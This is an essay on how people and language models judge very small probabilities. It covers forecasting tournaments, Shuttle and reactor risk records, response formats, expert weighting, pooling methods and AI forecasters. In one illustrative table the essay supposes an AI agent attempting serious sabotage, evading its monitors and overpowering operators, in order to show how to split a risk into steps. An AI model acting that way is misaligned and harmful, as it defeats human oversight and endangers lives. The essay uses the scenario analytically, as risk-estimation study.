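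The XPT was meant to help fill the gap between ordinary questions and catastrophes. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' fields. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule.

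### Four surprises about AI

The largest surprises in the XPT were about AI. The table shows the average probabilities each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
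| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a 1 in 32,000 probability of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the speed of AI progress probably drove all four. In the extreme case where the Olympiad result implied the other three, only that result counts as evidence, and it favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or less than 4 to 1.

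A single surprise at 2.3% is little evidence of poor calibration. A calibrated forecaster who gives that probability to each of 38 independent events has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and commentators will naturally focus on the one that did. An observer who is 99% sure that a forecaster's 2.3% is right, and who thinks the true probability is 10% if it is wrong, should still be 96% sure after the event happens. If the forecaster had said one in a million, the observer's confidence should fall to 0.1%. A few surprises can therefore refute an extremely small probability, but hardly anyone had given one for these questions.

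The surprises are better evidence of an error about one subject, AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind, and AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important ones. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of a major result by the end of 2027, and had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by that September.

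Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of change. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment. XPT participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

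The record gives a reason to distrust small probabilities that depend on AI progressing slowly, but it does not support multiplying every small probability by a correction factor. Most of it concerns dates, scores and amounts of money, and the lowest probability given to something that then happened, 2.3%, is far above the superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030.

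### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineers calculate much smaller probabilities than tournaments ask for, and there is now enough experience to check a few of their calculations. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely the loss of a shuttle was. Working engineers said about 1 in 100 per flight, and management said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that management's figure would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

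*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight and *Columbia* on its 113th, in 2003. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Under management's figure, the chance of two or more losses was about one in a million.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. NASA later reconstructed the risk as roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the program. The flight record doesn't confirm the higher figure, since at 1 in 10 there was only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* safely. The failure rate of earlier rockets was already available and would have been a better starting point. A safety officer told Feynman that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier launches had failed,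 or about 1 in 24.

The nuclear record is less clear. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of such accidents was about 0.7. There had been three well-known ones: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%.

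That comparison is somewhat unfair to the study, which analysed two American reactors and not the Soviet design used at Chernobyl. The United States has had one such accident at a large power station since the study, in over 4,500 reactor-years of operation. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time is 20%, so the American record alone is not enough to refute the estimate. Counting the three melted cores at Fukushima separately would make the study look worse, but the same tsunami caused them all.

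Engineers who overlook a shared cause like this can estimate too low a probability, the opposite error from that of the people who looked at Fischhoff's spinners. Suppose a reactor has three backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. Multiplying gives a one in a million chance that all three fail, but that assumes they fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood has knocked out all of them at once, the true figure is about a thousand times higher. A panel that reviewed the Rasmussen report in 1978 concluded that the report had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

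### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this problem into a general argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound. Someone who has to decide what to do needs the overall probability, which also covers the case where it is not. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the analysis is sound, then

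P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but such analyses have a serious flaw 1 time in 1,000. Suppose also that without this analysis, a sensible person would have put the risk at 1 in 10,000. The chance that the analysis is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. That is 100 times the calculated risk, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the physicists have made a mistake, which repeating the calculation with more decimal places wouldn't reduce.

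The flaw may be in the theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues give the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected yield of about 6 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving a common form of lithium. They use the share of biomedical papers that journals had retracted, about 6 in every 100,000, as a rough floor for the rate of flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

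If an argument for safety is flawed, the reader should return to the probability they would have given without it. The flaw is not itself evidence of danger, so allowing for flaws doesn't inflate every risk. For example, the chance that a new bread recipe will destroy the world is negligible even without a safety argument, because people try new recipes every day. If the reader would have put that chance at one in a trillion, and a calculation puts it at one in a billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed adds nothing noticeable to the calculated risk. The same formula can also lower an estimate. If an alarming analysis puts a risk at 10% but has an even chance of being worthless, someone who would otherwise have said 1 in 10,000 should say about 5%.

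The objection still has some force, because the answer now depends on P(*X* | not *A*), which is the kind of judgment the analysis was meant to replace. One reader might put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at one in a trillion, which would change the result a hundredfold. A second analysis can narrow the gap if it uses different assumptions. If each analysis has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the extra risk in the physicists' example drops from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion. A second analysis based on the same theory doesn't protect against an error in that theory.

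The argument also applies to forecasters' informal reasoning. The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. Someone who sees a 10% chance that their view of AI progress is badly wrong can accept that estimate only if they also believe that the risk would be at most 1 in 100,000 if their view were wrong. After the Olympiad result, 10% does not seem a high estimate for such an error.

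### Tetlock and Taleb on rare, high-impact events

Nassim Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a more basic complaint about tournaments. In a 2013 paper, he and Tetlock distinguished yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the harm depends on how large the event is. Two experts may agree that there is a 1% chance of an accident costing over $10 billion but disagree about how large the losses above that threshold would be. If those losses follow a power law with an exponent of 2, the average such accident costs $20 billion. With an exponent of 1.1, it costs $110 billion. A question about the threshold would always give both experts the same score.

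In 2022, Taleb and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that claimed to assess extreme risks through "sports-like tournaments". Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme never aimed to assess extreme risks. US intelligence agencies had wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the programme supplied them. Tetlock and colleagues see their work and Taleb's as complementary. In their view, forecasters help tell real threats from false ones, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

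They illustrate this with two hypothetical curves, loosely based on tournament data. To catch half of the real threats, ordinary forecasters must accept false alarms in 31% of the harmless cases, and superforecasters in 16%. The ratio of correct to false alarms also depends on how rare real threats are. If half of all cases are real threats, superforecasters raise about three correct alarms for every false one. If 1 case in 1,000 is real, superforecasters raise about 320 false alarms for every correct one, roughly half the 620 that ordinary forecasters raise. Even with superforecasters, a government would have to be willing to respond to hundreds of false alarms for each real threat it caught.

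Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill may not carry over to rare events. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and say that neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. Some recent evidence from forecasts of quantities supports Taleb's side. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have very fat tails, in which case averaging more experts' forecasts may not bring the result closer to the truth.

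Tetlock and colleagues make a stronger argument in their own challenge to Taleb, who recommends strong precautions against risks that could ruin a whole system but accepts that some claimed risks are frivolous. They argue that nobody can separate the frivolous claims from the serious ones without judging how probable each is. Otherwise, they say, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They also ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a measured track record.

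## Does the response format change the number people give?

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

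The superforecasters, who gave percentages, had a median of 1% for extinction from any cause. The public's estimate was five times as high in the first survey and 150,000 times lower in the second, so a journalist who read only one survey could report that the public is either more worried than the superforecasters or far less worried.

### What changed between the two surveys

The institute changed the unit and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show which change affected the answers. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was slightly less likely than the last of these. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: percentages with and without examples, and "1 in X" with and without them. A fifth group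 could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

Earlier research suggests that examples and scales can shift answers even when the unit stays the same. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic clinicians how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone. The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the response scale offered more small probabilities to choose from, and training in making such judgments did not remove the effect. But such effects are usually far smaller than the one in the survey. The smaller reference number in Lichtenstein and colleagues' study lowered the estimates for botulism only by a factor of about four. People know something about causes of death, though, and most have probably never put a number on extinction.

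Both survey answers are hard to defend as considered beliefs. If the risk were constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last about 1,500 more years, and a 1 in 15 million chance would mean over a billion. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. This comparison suggests that the second answer is too low at least as clearly as it suggests that the first is too high. It doesn't settle the true figure, because humans are harder to wipe out than most mammals but have also invented new ways to cause their own extinction.

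Nobody has shown whether superforecasters and experts would shift as far as the public did. The wording should affect both groups less, because most of the experts had thought about these risks before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a thousandfold shift, 750 times smaller than the public's, would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI into about 1 in 260,000.

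The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says in Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In a post written with the institute, Morris described a plan to address this. Skilled and well-paid forecasters would judge tiny probabilities, and researchers would check whether the answers contradicted one another and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where the truth is known. Morris says the work has practical value because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. The institute does not appear to have published results from such a study.

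### Dots, decimals and "1 in X"

Researchers can isolate the effect of the response format by asking about a quantity they can measure. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson showed 80 students screens of 50,000 black and white dots for two seconds at a time. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of the dots were white. Half the students typed the share of white dots as a decimal, and the other half completed "1 in X". In a second experiment, different students saw a number in one of the two formats and added white dots to a black screen until the share looked right.

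Cohen and colleagues fitted a curve to each student's answers. The table shows what the average curves imply, with the decimals converted to "1 in X" for comparison.

| True or stated share | Estimate typed as a decimal | Estimate typed as "1 in X" | Dots made from a decimal | Dots made from "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 158 | 1 in 192 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 630 |
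| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,350 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 6,600 |

Students overestimated the share in both formats. The true shares varied a hundredfold, but the answers of students who typed "1 in X" varied only 18-fold. When the true share was 1 in 10,000, their estimates were about 12 times too high, while estimates typed as decimals were about four times too high. The format changed the answers by a factor of four at most, and at the smallest shares "1 in X" produced the higher estimates. This is evidence against the idea that the phrase by itself pushes people towards tiny numbers, although the students had something to look at and the survey respondents did not.

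The students were much more accurate when they turned numbers into dots. Cohen and colleagues judged decimals the better format for that task, but on the average curves decimals did better only for probabilities above about 1 in 700. A third group, who had to copy a screen of dots from memory, also made only small errors, so forgetting explains little of the bias. In another experiment, students converted decimals to "1 in X" and back, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that people probably represent the two formats as different mental quantities. If so, a forecaster fluent in percentages may not notice when their "1 in X" answer contradicts their percentage answer.

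Some psychologists recommend frequencies such as "10 out of 100", because people reason better with them on some problems. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians' average estimates were lower on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. Yet the clinicians rated a patient as more dangerous after answering "10 out of 100" than after answering "10%". A format can therefore lower the number people give while raising their concern about the risk.

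### Sliders, comparisons and drawings

On an ordinary slider from 0 to 100%, everything below 1% fits into a hundredth of the line. In *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) drew a magnifying glass over that part and spaced the values inside it logarithmically. In *Assessing Small Non-Zero Perceptions of Chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) instead added a second question, with finer options, for anyone who put the risk of swine flu between 0 and 1%. Some people who first answered 0% then gave a small positive number, so they had been rounding.

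A logarithmic slider makes small probabilities easier to enter, but its range can also influence the answer. Someone who has no idea and clicks at random has a 1% chance of landing below 1% on an ordinary slider. On a logarithmic slider that runs from certainty down to one in a billion, the chance is 78%, and the median click is about 1 in 32,000. If the slider ended at one in a million instead, the median click would be 1 in 1,000. An organiser can measure this influence by giving different forecasters sliders with different lower limits.

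Forecasters can compare risks instead of giving numbers. Morris suggests showing them a known risk, such as death by lightning, and asking whether the catastrophe is more or less likely. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people are fairly good at ordering risks. With nine reference events, spaced by factors of ten from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, an organiser could find the interval containing a forecaster's estimate in at most four comparisons. The first reference event might still bias the answers towards its own probability, so the organiser should vary it.

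Comparisons can also reveal that a forecaster doesn't believe a number they gave. If someone expects to live for 60 more years and puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, their own chance of dying in it is about 4%, assuming the risk is spread evenly over time. That is about four times the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. At 1 in 15 million, the same person's risk would be about 65 times smaller than the risk of being killed by lightning. A forecaster who sees both comparisons may immediately reject one or both.

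People can answer a question about the size of a loss by drawing a chart of how likely each size is. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, showed 619 adults 100 numbered balls, one at a time, in a minute, then asked them to predict another 100 balls drawn from the same bag. Some participants placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns to make a chart, and others answered direct questions about the average, the extremes and the values in between. The charts were more accurate than the direct answers on ten measures, both for individuals and for group averages. Charts also prevent some contradictions, because the chances always add up to 100%.

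In Goldstein and Rothschild's format, each ball stands for 1%, so a participant who believes an outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance must either give it no balls or overstate its chance tenfold. A designer could let people split the last ball into another 100, which would allow answers down to 1 in 10,000. Goldstein and Rothschild did not test a format that fine, and none of the outcomes in their bags was a rare disaster.

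An organiser can also choose whether to fix the values or the probabilities. They can ask how likely the dollar is to close below 80 roubles, or ask for the rate it has a 5% chance of closing at or below. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two methods with 1,147 people over seven surveys. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 when the probabilities were fixed and 0.26 when the values were fixed. Fixed probabilities therefore seem better for finding consistently good forecasters, although some participants misunderstood the task and gave their answers in the wrong order.

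Zhu and colleagues had to use a different score for each method, so part of the gap between methods may come from the scores. The lowest probability they fixed was 5%. For catastrophes, the equivalent question would be "What number of deaths has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded this year?" Forecasters wouldn't have to come up with a tiny probability themselves, but they would still have to understand what 1 in 1,000 means.

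### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

A forecaster who can't judge a tiny probability directly can break the catastrophe into several steps with larger probabilities. In 2021, for example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. The same method can produce much smaller numbers for other questions, such as whether an AI system will cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people this year.

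| Step | First estimate | Estimate if all earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent attempts serious sabotage | 10% | 10% |
| Its monitors miss the attempt | 20% | 20% |
| It reaches a system on which many lives depend | 10% | 50% |
| Operators fail to stop it in time | 25% | 50% |
| The damage kills at least 100,000 people | 20% | 50% |
| All five steps | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |

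The first column is wrong if the forecaster judged each step in isolation. An agent that has evaded its monitors is probably unusually capable, which makes every later step more likely. The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one takes the earlier steps into account, and in this example doing so gives an answer 25 times higher. Such conditional judgments may be hard for AI forecasters too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

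Small errors also multiply. If a forecaster overestimates each of five steps by a factor of 1.5, the final answer is too high by a factor of 1.5⁵, or 7.6. If that answer is 1 in 10,000, the true risk is 1 in 76,000. With five underestimates of the same size, it would be 1 in 1,300. Independent errors partly cancel. On a log scale, their combined size typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the final answer would be off by a factor of about 2.5. If a direct guess would be off by a factor of ten, splitting it into five steps reduces the error as long as each step is off by less than a factor of 1.6 when the errors all run in the same direction, or typically 2.8 when they are independent.

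Errors in the step estimates often run in the same direction, because people are reluctant to call a step almost certain. Suppose each of 20 steps has a true probability of 99.9%. The chance that all of them happen is 98%, but a cautious forecaster who says 95% for each step gets 36%. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and arrived at about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but surviving the early stages was strong evidence that Trump would survive the later ones.

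A chain also covers only one route to the disaster. If ten other routes are each as likely as the first, and no two can occur together, the total probability is 11 times as high. If a forecaster multiplies the steps of only the most vivid route and publishes the result as the probability of the disaster, that figure is a lower limit.

### Adding up a list of causes

Listing causes separately can raise the total probability people give. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as one category gave it 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. A list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it also gives them more chances to overestimate.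 Someone who never enters a number below 0.1% will give 20 causes of extinction a total of at least 2%.

People give too little weight to causes that a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to divide the reasons why a car fails to start among the branches of a diagram, one of which was "all other problems". With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to that branch. When the researchers removed several major branches, its share should have risen to 47%, but people gave it only 14%. A list of AI risks that omits an important route to catastrophe could mislead its users in the same way.

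The opposite happens when people are given the probabilities. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor (2023) told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants who also read how that total was divided among seven kinds of flea, with about 8% for each, rated the infection as less likely than those who saw only the total. Karmarkar and Kupor found this "unlikelihood effect" in 13 experiments and suggested that the low numbers make people think of the outcome as improbable.

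Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that most participants had given ratings close to the correct total, but a small group had given extremely low ones, which pulled down the average. In five of the experiments, the people who read the list were never told the total. Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. The list made no detectable difference among those who mentioned the 58%, but it had a large effect among those who didn't. Some had averaged the seven probabilities when they should have added them, which gave about 8% rather than 58%.

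In their other experiments, the effect shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the researchers checked that people remembered the total, showed them a diagram or gave them a practice sum. Ingendahl and colleagues still regard the effect as robust overall. The two lines of research are compatible, because Tversky and Koehler's students estimated every part and the researchers did the adding, while Karmarkar and Kupor's participants received the parts and had to combine them. An organiser who wants a total from a list should therefore do the arithmetic, show it to the forecaster and ask whether the result is believable.

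### Testing the experts first

Engineers and regulators often need numbers that no experiment can supply, so they have developed formal procedures for asking experts. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, the analyst first tests the experts. Each expert answers ten or more questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them.

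The three values create four ranges. Over ten questions, a calibrated expert should expect the truth to fall below the low value 0.5 times, in each of the two middle ranges 4.5 times, and above the high value 0.5 times. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much through bad luck. Consider two experts:

| Expert | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
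|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The second expert's ranges were too narrow and missed the true value six times out of ten. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight when the analyst combines answers to the real questions, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so the second expert would have almost no influence even without the cutoff.

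In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and graded the combined answers on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. The performance-weighted answers scored higher because their ranges were narrower, though the equally weighted answers were somewhat better calibrated. This is a reason for caution with catastrophes, since a narrower range is more likely to leave out the disaster.

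The model tests no probabilities smaller than 5%. An analyst could ask for a value with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, but ten questions would be far too few to check the answers.

The quantities in the questions can be tiny, however. An analyst can ask an expert to give a range for each of several failure rates, such as how many valves of a certain type fail per million hours, and count how often the true rate falls inside the range. An expert who does well on rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million has shown skill with very small numbers. The test needs only about ten questions because somebody has already measured each rate. This is the strongestevidence available about an expert's small probabilities, and it suits questions about AI systems' failure rates but not about an AI takeover.

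### Averaging estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Whatever the format, an organiser usually has to combine many answers into one. The method hardly matters when the answers are close together, but it matters more when they are far apart. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The organiser could take the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability *p* to the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

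| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.065% |
| Highest changes from 10% to 20% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0.076% |
| Lowest changes from one in a million to one in a billion | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.016% |
| Lowest changes to zero | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is 34 times the geometric mean of odds, and the most worried expert's answer accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean. Every expert's answer affects the geometric mean in proportion to its order of magnitude, so a single careless zero can reduce it to zero, whatever the other four experts say. In the XPT, 7 of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI were exactly zero, 6 of them from superforecasters. Analysts who use the geometric mean have to drop or replace these zeros.

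The right way to average the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each expert has a different theory, and the organiser thinks exactly one is right but has no idea which, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. By the same reasoning, a small chance that an analysis is flawed can matter more than the risk it calculates. If the experts are all making noisy estimates of the same number, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean or the median will usually be closer to that number.

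The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the experts' estimates are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose an incident occurs that all five experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each expert's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order matters. Updating the pooled 2.2% gives 18.5%, but pooling the five updated estimates gives 12.6%.

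Averaging forecasts with the geometric mean of odds can change a total that the experts agree on. Suppose one expert puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from a pandemic at 0.1%, and another says the reverse. If the two disasters can't both happen, both experts put the total risk at 10.1%. The arithmetic means are 5.05% for each risk, which add up to that total. The geometric means of odds give about 1% for each risk, which add up to only 2.1%.

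Neyman connects the choice of average to the scoring rule. The arithmetic mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert under the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds does so under the log score. These guarantees hold whatever the outcome, but they don't show how the experts went wrong.

The median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. This limits the effect of typing errors and careless zeros, but also of answers from a minority that has good reasons for alarm. In the public survey, the averaging method could matter almost as much as the response format. If one respondent in 100 had answered "1 in 2", the arithmetic mean would have been at least 0.5%, or 75,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million.

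## How well do language models forecast unlikely events, and how does training change that?

An organiser who needs hundreds of probability estimates can now get them from language models instead of recruiting people. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking a commercial forecasting system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system's estimate was 7%, which took five minutes, cost $8 and came with citations to 212 sources. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%.

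On ordinary questions, the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Evidence about the systems' probabilities below 1% is scarce, and the usual training methods provide little information about that range.

### Level with superforecasters on ordinary questions

The main comparison of language models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test, found that expert forecasters beat the best language model. About a year later, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, equal to roughly one more year of progress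 by the models.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The human data are limited, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026.

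Metaculus runs a contest between a team of its best human forecasters (Pros) and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Chance could easily explain the summer gap (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

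Alexander concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, except on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in November.

Results on ForecastBench's market questions are harder to interpret because the questions include a recent market price, which a model can copy. *Not So Fast*, a critique by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recomputed the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed signs of doing better than the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models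 scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect (Epoch AI). Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the benchmark already includes many unlikely events, but we can learn little from its scores about how well models forecast them. Before an adjustment for difficulty, its index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions about events that each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and one of the events happens. A forecaster who gives the true probability every time would score 96.839, and one who always says zero would score 96.838.

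A model that copies prediction-market prices also copies their errors. A contract on a disaster can stay at 3 cents however small the true probability is, so a model that repeats that price could give a forecast thousands of times too high.

### What is known between 0 and 10%

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. Many events had several possible outcomes, each with its own yes-or-no contract, for a total of 72,136 contracts. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. The worst-calibrated model did much worse in those ranges. Models often gave such forecasts, so this helps explain the difference in their overall scores.

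This is encouraging evidence that events rarely happen when a good model gives them a low probability. But Yang and colleagues' calibration chart groups all forecasts from 0 to 10% in one bin, so it cannot show whether the model distinguishes a 5% chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance.

The data might support a finer test. If a model gave each of 10,000 contracts a probability of about 1 in 1,000, about ten should have paid out if its forecasts were well calibrated. That is enough to check the rate to within a factor of about two. The true margin of error would be wider, because contracts on the same event are related (only one team can win a championship). About three-quarters of the events were in sports, where long records make base rates easy to find.

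Astral Codex Ten asked the same two commercial systems about a more unusual event, whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. These forecasts were closer in percentage points than the two for respiratory infections, but further apart as a ratio (2.2 compared with 1.3). Two questions are far too few to show a pattern. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, disregarded the answers, partly because there is less data on how these systems handle truly unusual events.

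Agreement between models is weak evidence because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket without letting them search for news. On events after the models' training data ended, the squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62. The four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 they would have scored by always forecasting the overall frequency. The newer Claude versions were no more accurate than the older ones.

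### Round numbers and repeated answers

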